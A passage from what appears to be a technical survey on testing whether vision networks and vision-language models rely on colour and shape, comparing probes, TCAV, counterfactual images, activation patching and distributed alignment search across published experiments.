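Comparing red and green bars within each orientation corrects the error without editing any images. Red and green horizontal bars both get 1, and red and green vertical bars both get 0, so the difference between colours is zero in each orientation. This works because orientation is the only other property correlated with colour. In photographs, many properties are correlated with colour, and Goyal and colleagues argue that testers usually cannot account for them all.

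They repeated the experiment with other mixtures of colours and added two estimates from a VAE, the kind of generative model described earlier. For the first estimate, the VAE generates a red and a green image from the same random code. For the second, it encodes a real image and generates a copy in the other colour. The tester then compares the network's outputs for the two. The table also includes the difference the formula gives for a perfect classifier. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

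| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True effect | VAE, generated pairs | VAE, real image and copy | Difference in averages | Difference for a perfect classifier | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.00 | – | – | – | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
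| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The difference in averages is always close to the value for a perfect classifier, which does not use colour, so it mostly reflects how the researchers mixed the colours and provides little information about the network. The TCAV score was slightly lower for the network in which colour had a true effect of 0.47 than for the one that did not use colour.

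Estimates from the VAE's generated pairs were within 0.05 of the true effect, but the second estimate was much too low in the last three rows, possibly because the code still contained some of the real image's colour, so the copy changed too little. Monteiro and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they edited smiles.

### Coloured digits

In the next experiment, Goyal and colleagues gave each of the ten digits its own average colour and varied the colour of individual images around it with spread σ. Colour predicts the digit better when σ is smaller. They trained a large convolutional network for each value of σ. Each effect is the mean absolute change over the ten classes, so its maximum is 0.2.

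| σ | True effect | Difference in averages | TCAV | VAE, generated pairs | VAE, real image and copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.154 | 0.160 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.147 | 0.155 | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.135 | 0.152 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.070 | 0.071 |
| 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.121 | 0.139 | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.130 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
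| 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.118 | 0.117 | 0.061 | 0.062 |

Both VAE estimates are within 0.005 of the true effect. The difference in averages is 1.6 to 2.1 times too large, but it ranks the seven networks correctly. TCAV ranks them nearly correctly, though the size of its score is hard to compare with the other columns because it is normally a share of images, not a change in probability. Correlational scores can therefore be useful for ranking similar networks that all rely on colour to some extent. With the bars, they failed at the more basic task of telling a network that uses colour from one that doesn't.

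As a control, the researchers gave a random half of the images a dummy label unrelated to the digit, and estimated its effect at 0.003. They also found that the large network relied more on colour than two simpler ones did.

### Pasted objects and blonde hair

Two further experiments used photographs. In the first, Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They picked these two classes because networks often confuse them. When the classes were easy to tell apart, the networks did not use the object.

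In the second, networks classified faces as female or male, and the feature was blonde hair. No real photographs show these people with only their hair colour changed, so the researchers approximated the true effect using StarGAN, a generative model that can change hair colour realistically.

| Feature | Share of bathrooms or women / showers or men with it | True effect (StarGAN for hair) | VAE, generated pairs | VAE, real image and copy | Difference in averages | TCAV |
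|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Object | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| Object | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Object | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 | 0.944 |
| Blonde hair | 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| Blonde hair | 95% / 5% | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.642 | 0.978 |
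| Blonde hair | 98% / 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.440 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| Blonde hair | 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 1.000 |
| Blonde hair | 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 | 0.953 |

The difference in averages is too large in every row. Where hair colour and sex are least correlated, the difference is three times the StarGAN estimate, and TCAV still gives 0.755.

The hair results are weaker evidence for the VAE than the digit results. The StarGAN figure and the second VAE estimate both come from comparing each real photograph with a generated copy. Any error from this procedure could affect both, so their close agreement does not show that either is correct. With the pasted object, where the true effect is known, the second VAE estimate was up to 0.35 too low.

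### Features that a network contains but may not use

Linear probes can also mislead because a layer may contain information that the rest of the network never uses. Hermann and Lampinen tested this with images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They could decode colour perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50 and from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Shape was the next easiest to decode, followed by texture. The networks had learned no task, so the perfect score could not mean that they had learned to classify by colour. Their random weights still pass on a mixture of the pixel values, and a linear probe can recover the colour from it.

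Training the networks to classify shape made colour harder to decode, but probes still decoded it better than chance. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, probes could decode colour almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet. Shape was much harder to decode, and at two layers it was harder to decode than before training. This matches Scimeca and colleagues' results from testing networks on mismatched images.

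In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on 32-bit strings containing an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and a hard one, which needs several layers. To measure reliance, they tested the networks on data where only one feature predicted the label. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it was right 80 per cent of the time and the hard one 90 per cent. Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could read the hard one reliably only when the network relied on it. This suggests that decoding a feature is better evidence of reliance when the feature is hard to compute. Colour is easy to compute in most images, so decoding it is weak evidence. A tester should at least compare the result with that of a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

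*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports a similar gap in trained networks. It used style-transfer images from Geirhos and colleagues, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. There are 16 classes, so chance accuracy is 6.25 per cent.

| Network | Probe reads shape | Probe reads texture | Network names shape | Network names texture |
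|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% | 41.1% |

Probes decoded shape more accurately than texture from AlexNet's convolutional layers, yet the network's answers matched texture more often than shape. These results are not fully comparable, because the probes were trained on style-transfer images and the network on ordinary photographs, but that difference cannot easily explain the reversal. Shape also became harder to decode in AlexNet's later layers, so the network seems to discard some shape information before it classifies the image.

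A poor probe result also doesn't show that a layer is unimportant. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects. They used interchange interventions, which replace some of the activations on one image with those from another. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the patches containing objects, yet replacing those activations changed the prediction. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing the activations didn't change the prediction. The study used one trained network and 20 pairs of images, so it shows that such mismatches exist but not how common they are.

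*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the internal features that a probe weights heavily with those that the model's output is sensitive to. The paper reports that removing features used only by the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Removing features that both used changed the model's output much more often.

### What probes are good for

Probes need no edited images, so they are useful for features that nobody can edit cleanly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept to find that a network associated dumbbells with arms. A tester can try dozens of concepts this way, then make edited images for the few that score high.

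TCAV can also give the right answer when its examples separate the concepts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then measured how much accuracy each network lost without the captions. Their examples of the caption concept had all the other pixels shuffled, so the caption no longer appeared with a recognisable picture. For cabs and cucumbers, TCAV's scores for picture and caption closely matched these losses. When 50 people looked at heat maps of important pixels, they identified the more important feature only 52 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50.

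Probing an untrained network takes little compute and can predict which features training will favour. Hermann and Lampinen found that the order of features seen when probing untrained networks (colour, shape, texture) matched the order of preference after training. A tester could use such a prediction to decide to begin with colour.

Correlational methods can also help locate information. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many units in a ResNet-50 encode each feature by checking which activations stay similar across images with the same shape or the same texture. It attributed 349 of the last stage's 2,048 units to shape and 692 to texture. Training on restyled images raised the shape count to 536, with most of the change in the last two stages. A tester who wants to intervene on shape inside the network could start with those stages. The counts should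 be treated with caution because BagNet-9, which examines patches too small to contain an outline, still got 276 shape units. Many of the 349 may therefore respond to small pieces of contour.

A probe can work as a monitor even if the model doesn't use the feature it finds. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to read how much of a task a robot still had to do. When the reading stopped advancing, the robot was usually having difficulty, for example because of blurred or discoloured camera images. The probe detected such episodes at least as well as two methods trained on examples of other kinds of disturbance.

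### Three grades of evidence

Bhardwaj and colleagues also distinguish three claims people make when they say a network "represents" a feature. The table applies these claims to a shape probe trained on activations for red circles and green squares.

| Grade | Test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Weak decodability | The probe names the shape correctly on new red circles and green squares. | It may be reading colour. |
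| Strong decodability | The same probe, without further training, also works on green circles and red squares. | The network may compute shape without using it. |
| Steerability | Moving the activations along the probe's direction changes the output as a real change of shape would. | Another layer, direction or size of step may give a different result. |

The second test uses counterfactual images but examines only the probe's reading. The third changes the activations and examines the model's output. If the probe's weights are w, the change is

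new activations = old activations + (desired reading − current reading) × w / |w|²

This moves the probe's reading by exactly the desired amount. The tester then compares the resulting output with the model's output for a real counterfactual image. If the two agree, the direction steers the output.

These grades can differ widely, as they did for the robot model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. On ordinary recordings, a probe at an early layer predicted very well what share of the task remained (R² = 0.95). But changing the instruction from "pear" to "apple" while keeping the images the same hardly changed the prediction, so the probe was apparently using only the images.

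Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a probe at a later layer on data that included examples with changed instructions, which they labelled as no progress. The probe responded to the changed instructions, but its accuracy on ordinary recordings fell to R² = 0.33. They call this strong decodability, although their definition requires the probe to work without retraining. The new probe may simply have learned to detect an instruction that does not match the robot's movements.

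The activations contained information about the changed instruction, but the robot did not act on it. In a separate test, the researchers changed the name of the fruit in ten trials, and the robot reached for the original fruit every time.

The first probe's direction did not steer the robot either. The researchers changed the activations to indicate that the robot was 20 per cent further through the task. Probes at later layers registered no change, and the robot's actions did not become like those from later in the task. The researchers tried only one direction, one layer and one step size, so the model may still use progress in a way this test missed.

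A direction can fail to steer because the probe chose it badly. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) traces one cause to probes trained without regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In a limited sample, even a direction that the network does not use will have a small covariance with the feature by chance. For uncorrelated units, the weight that ordinary regression gives a unit is

weight = covariance with the feature / variance of the unit

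Suppose a unit that the network uses has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, so its weight is 0.5. An unused unit with variance 0.001 and a chance covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 1. The unused unit barely affects the probe's accuracy because it varies so little, but when the tester moves the activations along the probe's direction, it changes twice as much as the used unit. Adding a penalty of 0.1 to both variances changes the weights to about 0.45 and 0.01. Researchers often choose the penalty by how well the probe decodes new data. *Pretty Linear Liars* recommends trying a range of penalties and keeping the one whose direction works best in interventions.

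## Changing colour and shape inside the network

Recolouring an image shows whether colour affects a network's answer, but not which layer carries the colour or whether the network keeps colour separate from shape. To find that out, researchers can change the network's activations instead of the image. If replacing some of the activations at one layer has the same effect as recolouring the object, those activations carry colour information that the later layers use.

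### Activation patching

The basic method is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call the image that supplies activations the source and the image that receives them the base. To test colour, the steps are:

1. Run the network on the source, such as a red circle, and store the activations at one layer.
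2. Run it on the base, such as a green circle, up to the same layer.
3. Replace some of the base's activations with the stored ones.
4. Let the network finish, and compare its output with its outputs for the two unedited images.

If the output moves towards the one for the red circle, the replaced activations influence the answer. An edit is informative only if it replaces part of what the later layers receive, such as the activations for one region of the image. If it replaces everything, the rest of the network runs exactly as it does on the red circle. Starting from images that the model classifies correctly, as *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does, also helps ensure that the results reflect how the model solves the task rather than noise.

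Most of this work uses vision transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the image. At every layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's running total, called the residual stream. An extra token, the CLS token, gathers information from the others, and in the standard design the classifier reads only this token at the end.

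### Following a count through the layers

Probes and patching disagreed in Huang and Chang's counting model, which has 12 layers and counts black squares and rectangles perfectly. The researchers took an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy without B, then moved activations between the two images at each layer.

| Activations replaced | Source → base | Layers where the count changes |
|---|---|---|
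| B's patches | Two objects → one | Early: 1 becomes 2 |
| The empty patches where B was | One object → two | Early: 2 becomes 1 |
| A's patch | Two objects → one | Middle: 1 becomes 2 |
| A's patch | One object → two | Middle: 2 becomes 1 |
| CLS token | Either way | Final |

Object A is the same in both images, so by the middle layers its token must contain some information about the rest of the image. This information is not an exact count. In a test with three objects, inserting the rectangle's token into an image of the rectangle alone raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. This fits the poor accuracy of probes on these tokens.

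Probes could read the count from the CLS token with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the token had no effect until the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that before then, attention is still adding information from the object tokens, which would counteract the edit. In the final layers, the object tokens also contain the count, but attention no longer seems to pass it on.

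They call this explanation preliminary, and the evidence is limited to the same 20 pairs and single model. Replacing one token also leaves the others unchanged, so if several tokens contain the same information, replacing any one of them may have no effect, even if the network uses them together.

### Finding a direction for colour

A network may spread colour over many units that also respond to shape. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two hidden units, which we can treat as a detector of red circles. "Red" is 1 for red and 0 for green, and "circle" is 1 for a circle and 0 for a square:

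first unit = 0.94 × red − 0.34 × circle

second unit = 0.34 × red + 0.94 × circle

The network outputs "yes" if the sum of its two units is above 1.8. A green circle gives (−0.34, 0.94) and a red circle gives (0.60, 1.28), so only the red circle gets a "yes". If we copy just the first unit from the red circle to the green one, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. If we copy just the second, the sum is −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94. The output stays "no" both times, even though the network uses colour.

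The colour lies along the direction v = (0.94, 0.34), which has length 1. To replace only the colour, we change the activations along that direction:

new activations = base + (v · source − v · base) × v

Here v · source is 1 and v · base is 0, so the new activations are (0.60, 1.28), exactly those of a red circle. The same edit turns a green square's activations into a red square's, so it changes colour without affecting shape.

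In a real network, nobody knows the direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds it by trial and adjustment:

1. Collect pairs of base and source images, and work out what the network should answer if the base had the source's colour.
2. Start with a random direction, make the replacement and let the network finish.
3. Adjust the direction by gradient descent so that the expected answer becomes more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
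4. Test the direction on new pairs. The share that gives the expected answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A feature with many values may need several directions, which together form a subspace. In the original method, the researcher chooses how many directions to use. Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number as well.

A subspace can get a perfect score without representing the intended variable. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that scored 100 per cent in a language model that judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer inspection showed that the subspace contained the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

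*Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, a student project by Bunnapradist, applied DAS to a ResNet-18 that sorted simple pictures into three invented classes. Background colour, object colour and object shape all helped to predict the class. The interchange accuracy was 95 per cent for background colour, 76 for object colour and 68 for shape. Each feature had only 60 pairs, so the results for object colour and shape differ by about five pairs. The background result is clearer, and suggests that the network relied on background colour as a shortcut.

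### Separate subspaces for colour and shape

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, used DAS to find out how vision transformers store colour and shape. Their images contained simple objects in 256 combinations of 16 shapes and 16 colours. In the first task, a model had to decide whether two objects were the same in both colour and shape. In the second, it saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether both pairs showed the same relation, "same" or "different". The researchers added random noise to the colours so that no two objects had identical pixel values and a model could not solve the task by comparing single pixels.

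They concentrated on CLIP and DINOv2, a model that learned from images without labels. After further training on 6,400 images, both scored over 99 per cent on the first task and over 98 per cent on the second.

To find the colour subspace for the first task, the researchers used base images whose objects differed only in colour, such as an orange cross and a brown one. The source image contained a brown object. Replacing the orange with brown should change the answer for the base image from "different" to "same". The correct answer for the source image was also "different", so an edit that copied that answer would fail. The researchers also trained the edit in the other direction, from "same" to "different", and repeated the process for shape.

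Researchers found separate subspaces for colour and shape in CLIP's early layers, and could change one property without affecting the other. From about layer 5, edits to the object tokens did no better than chance. DINOv2 gave similar results, while three models with less pre-training and one with none showed the separation less clearly.

The attention patterns help explain why the edits stopped working. In CLIP's early layers, each object's tokens exchange information mainly with one another. Attention between the two objects peaks at layer 6 in the first task, when the network seems to compare them. After that, the object tokens attend almost entirely to the background, so the network may continue processing there. The failure from layer 5 therefore shows only that changing colour in the object tokens comes too late, and the network may still use colour.

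Lepori and colleagues also replaced both objects' colour codes with a single invented code, which should change the model's answer to "same" if the objects had differed only in colour. The replacement worked well in early layers when the invented code was the sum of two real ones, less well when it was their average, and not at all when it was random numbers. The model can therefore compare some new colour codes, but not arbitrary ones.

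If a network stores colour and shape separately, it also needs a way to record which colour goes with which shape. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) presents evidence that a model that handles images and text uses position to link them. The researchers asked the model for the colour of a named shape among four objects, then replaced that object's internal position code with another object's. The model's answer shifted towards the other object's colour. A tester who finds a colour subspace should therefore check that editing it changes the intended object.

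### Separability and new combinations

Lepori and colleagues then trained the models on only 32 of the 256 combinations, with each shape appearing in just two colours. They measured how separable the two features were in each model by averaging the best accuracy of the colour and shape edits. Models with more separable features scored higher on familiar combinations, on new combinations, and on new shapes and colours. The table gives the scores for new combinations of familiar shapes and colours.

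| Pre-training | Images used (millions) | Comparing two objects | Comparing two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 98.5% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 95.7% | 84.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 1.28 | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| None | – | 76.0% | 50.0% |

This correlation across only six models is weak evidence that separability causes better generalisation. CLIP and DINOv2 had by far the most pre-training, which could explain both their separability and their generalisation. The researchers add that some of the images used to train the edits contained new combinations, so a link with performance on new combinations is not very surprising.

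In a second experiment, the researchers tested the effect directly. They trained models without pre-training and added a penalty that pushed shape into one half of the numbers at layer 3 and colour into the other half. On the two-object task, this raised accuracy on new combinations from 76.0 to 86.1 per cent. Separating the features therefore helps, but a penalty that made attention work within objects first and between them later helped more, raising accuracy to 92.3 per cent. On the harder task, neither penalty alone brought accuracy above 55 per cent, but together they raised it to 77.4 per cent.

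### When the probe works and the edit does not

Lepori and colleagues used the task with two pairs to compare probing with intervention on the same information. To solve it, a model should first judge each pair as "same" or "different", then compare the two judgements. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to read the judgement for a pair, then added the probe's direction for "different" to the tokens of pairs that were the same. If the model used that direction, its final answer should change.

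In CLIP, the probe became almost perfectly accurate at about layer 5 and stayed that way through the last layer. The edit worked reliably at layer 5, but its success rate dropped sharply after that. A tester who used only the probe would miss this drop. As a control, the researchers added the direction that a pair already had, such as "same" to a pair that was the same. This had little effect at any layer.

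The edits also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in the three models with less pre-training. Halving or doubling the size of the edits in two of these models did not help much. Perhaps these models have no general code for "same" and "different", as Lepori and colleagues conclude. The probes may also have found directions that the models do not use.

### Why accurate probes can choose unused directions

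As described earlier, *Pretty Linear Liars* traces this mistake to unregularised probes, which can give large weights to unused directions because of chance correlations. In a sample of n examples, the typical weight on a direction unrelated to the feature is

weight ≈ (spread of the feature) / (spread along the direction × √n)

where spread means standard deviation. If one unrelated direction has a tenth of the spread of another, its weight will typically be ten times as large.

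The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model, by probing for people's birth years. To check a direction, they took the activations for a person born in the 1920s and replaced the component along that direction with the one from a source person born in the 1980s. The model's predicted decade should then move towards the 1980s. In the table, the decoding error measures how well each direction reads the year from the activations, and the intervention error is the squared distance between the predicted decade after the edit and the source person's decade.

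| Direction | Decoding error | Intervention error | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The unregularised probe had the lowest decoding error, but editing along its direction gave an intervention error of 13.7, the same as making no edit. The penalised probe decoded the year less accurately but roughly halved the intervention error, as DAS did. Its direction was also close to the DAS direction, although the researchers had used interventions only to choose the size of the penalty.

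Testing the probe on new data does not always reveal the problem. It did for Llama, where the unregularised probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unregularised probe was still about ten times as accurate as the regularised one on new data, even though editing along its direction had almost no effect.

The paper recommends choosing the penalty by its results in interventions, which also guards against too large a penalty, since that makes the edits worse again. Neither test used a vision model, and the theory covers probes that predict a continuous number. Colour probes usually predict a category, so how much this problem affects them has yet to be tested.

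### Can a learned direction create its own effect?

DAS has a different weakness. It searches for any direction that produces the expected answer, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that it can find one the network does not normally use. Their smallest example has three hidden units. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

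Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and the source's value replaces the base's along (0.71, 0.71, 0), a direction that combines the first two units. The base's activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit has the expected effect even though the third unit, which normally carries the signal, has not changed. In a colour test, the first unit could be one that responds to colour but isn't used by any later layer.

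Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2, a language model. They gave it sentences that mention two people and stop just before a name. The right answer is the name that has occurred only once. Earlier work had found that the MLP at layer 8 contributes little to this task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream, both meant to switch the model's answer to the wrong name. In the table, a fall of 100 per cent means that, on average, the model no longer scores the right name above the wrong one.

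| What the researchers replaced | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main later components ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

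The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that the rest of the network cannot read. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in a similar test. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the MLP random weights, so such an effect does not have to depend on anything the MLP has learned.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and make three more specific objections.

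First, Wu and colleagues argue that Makelov and colleagues' test would reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out the unit that carries the signal. The part of it that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and this one is shorter. After it is rescaled, the output is 5. Rescaling the corresponding part of the suspect direction also gives 5, so the test accepts both directions. This example shows that the test can miss the problem, but not that it rejects good directions.

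Second, Wu and colleagues consider changing only 4 per cent of answers a failure to find anything, since their own studies often reach much higher figures. A model's preference can halve without changing its answer, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three components with effects of this size could together change it.

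The third objection concerns a separate experiment on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may just make the model return the source's answer, and probably won't work for other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentences for testing.

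The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, their directions in the residual stream changed 70 per cent of answers, while those in the MLP changed 4 per cent. Makelov and colleagues also accept that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, although they think this unlikely. For a colour test, the residual stream is safer to search because all information about a token has to pass through it.

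### Controls for internal edits

Lepori and colleagues followed this advice and searched for colour and shape in the residual stream. They also repeated their edits using the wrong object from the source image. These edits did no better than chance, which suggests that the successful ones moved the colour or shape of a particular object rather than general information about the image. Their design was less strict in the task with two pairs, where copying the source's answer would have given the expected result about half the time. This may be why accuracy stayed near 50 per cent in later layers.

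Researchers can also limit overfitting by using separate sets of pairs for training, choosing the settings and the final test. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used sets of 1,024, 256 and 64 pairs, respectively, to look for the carried digit in addition. It compared several layers and three random seeds before the final test. The edits produced the expected answer for only 1 of the 64 pairs in one version of the model and 8 in the other. Because DAS can fail, a high score on new pairs is more informative.

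Random edits of the same size provide another baseline. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports that removing features that mattered to both a language model and a probe changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. In a stricter test, with features chosen on half of the data and tested on the other half, the figures were 12, 9 and 1 per cent, so the gap between shared and probe-only features was much smaller.

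Even a successful edit may produce activations that no real image would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They found such shifts with three common methods, including DAS. A shift is harmless if it does not affect the later layers, but it can activate parts of the network that normally play no role. Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts by adding a penalty to DAS for moving away from natural activations, and in a large language model this did not make the edits less accurate.

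Grant and colleagues also mention an argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a non-linear version of the search could match almost any algorithm to a network if it were flexible enough. This is a good reason to prefer linear directions, which give the search less freedom.

The steerability test described earlier compares the output after an internal edit with the output for a real counterfactual image. When the tester can make the recoloured image, comparing the activations at the edited layer is also useful. If the outputs match but the activations are far apart, the edit may be working through a route the network does not normally use.

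## Testing vision-language models with recoloured objects

An image classifier always chooses among a fixed set of labels. A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and replies in words, so the tester sets the task by writing the prompt. Usually, a vision encoder such as CLIP turns the image into tokens, and a language model uses these and the prompt to predict the reply word by word.

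The language model has learned from text that includes many sentences in which strawberries are red, so it can answer "red" to a question about a strawberry's colour without using the image. The table shows three questions a tester could ask about a photograph of a strawberry recoloured blue.

| Question | Correct answer | Revealing wrong answer | What the wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
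| What is this object? | Strawberry | Blueberry | The name follows colour, not shape. |
| What colour is this object? | Blue | Red | The answer follows the colour that the model associates with strawberries. |
| What colour are strawberries usually? | Red | Blue | The answer follows the pixels although the question asks for general knowledge. |

Recolouring the strawberry should change the model's answer about its present colour, but not about its name or usual colour. A single flip rate for all three questions would be meaningless because it would combine correct changes with errors. The model can use colour as a shortcut for naming the object, and shape as a shortcut for reporting its present colour, because an object shaped like a strawberry is usually but not always red.

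Small differences in wording also matter. "What colour is this strawberry?" names the object, so the model could answer "red" from the word alone. If the question uses "this object" instead, the model has to identify the object from the image.

### Visual CounterFact

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built a dataset of recoloured objects called Visual CounterFact. They made the colour images in four steps:

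1. They collected 622 objects with a typical colour. For 190 of these, at least 30 per cent of the participants in an earlier psychology study had listed the same colour as an attribute. The language model GPT-4o suggested colours for the rest.
2. They searched the web for pictures of each object on a white background. GPT-4o rated up to three candidates for the right object, colour, background and realism, and the researchers kept the best one. This left 575 objects.
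3. They asked one of the models they would later test, LLaVA-Next, for the object's colour. The new colour was a random choice from the five common colours that the model considered least likely, excluding close matches such as orange for red.
4. A segmentation model marked the object, and the researchers changed the hue inside the mask but kept the saturation and brightness values. They wrote separate rules for grey and black objects, which have almost no hue to change.

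GPT-4o checked the originals, but the paper describes no check of the recoloured copies. Changing the hue this way also changes luminance, as in the earlier strawberry pixel example. The best evidence that the edits worked is that the models named the new colours nearly as accurately as the old ones.

The researchers tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They asked questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?", changing the object's name to match the image. The table gives the models' accuracy in 2025.

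| Model | "This", original image | "This", recoloured | "Most", original image | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The effect of recolouring depended almost entirely on the prompt. When the question was about "this" object, recolouring lowered accuracy by at most 4 points. The remaining errors were typically confusions between similar colours, such as gold and orange, so the models seldom replaced the colour in the image with the usual one. When the question was about "most" objects, the same edit lowered accuracy by 40 to 46 points, because the models often gave the colour in the image.

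A model could answer "red" by looking at the red strawberry in the original image, so the high scores for "most" on the original images don't prove that the models had learned the usual colours. Asking the question without an image would test whether they had. The objects have well-known colours, though, so missing knowledge probably explains little of the drop. A question about "most strawberries" is also slightly ambiguous when it appears next to a picture of one strawberry.

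*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, June 2026) tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, using a clearer wording, "What color is a strawberry usually?". On recoloured images, accuracy ranged from 17.7 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 55.7 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger version of PaliGemma also did better than the smaller one, with 44.6 against 32.4 per cent. Accuracy was between 86 and 96 per cent when the image showed the usual colour or the question was about the colour in the image.

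LLaVA-NeXT scored 21.7 per cent with the clearer wording, compared with 37.9 per cent for "most" in the earlier study. But the studies used different numbers of images, 467 and 575, so wording may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Where the answer changes inside the model

Golovanevsky and colleagues also looked for the layer at which the colour in the image replaces the usual one. They applied the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to the activations at each layer. When they asked LLaVA-Next about "most" strawberries and showed it a blue one, the probability of "red" rose in the middle to late layers, and "blue" overtook it in the last few. When they asked about "this" strawberry, "blue" was well ahead by the middle layers.

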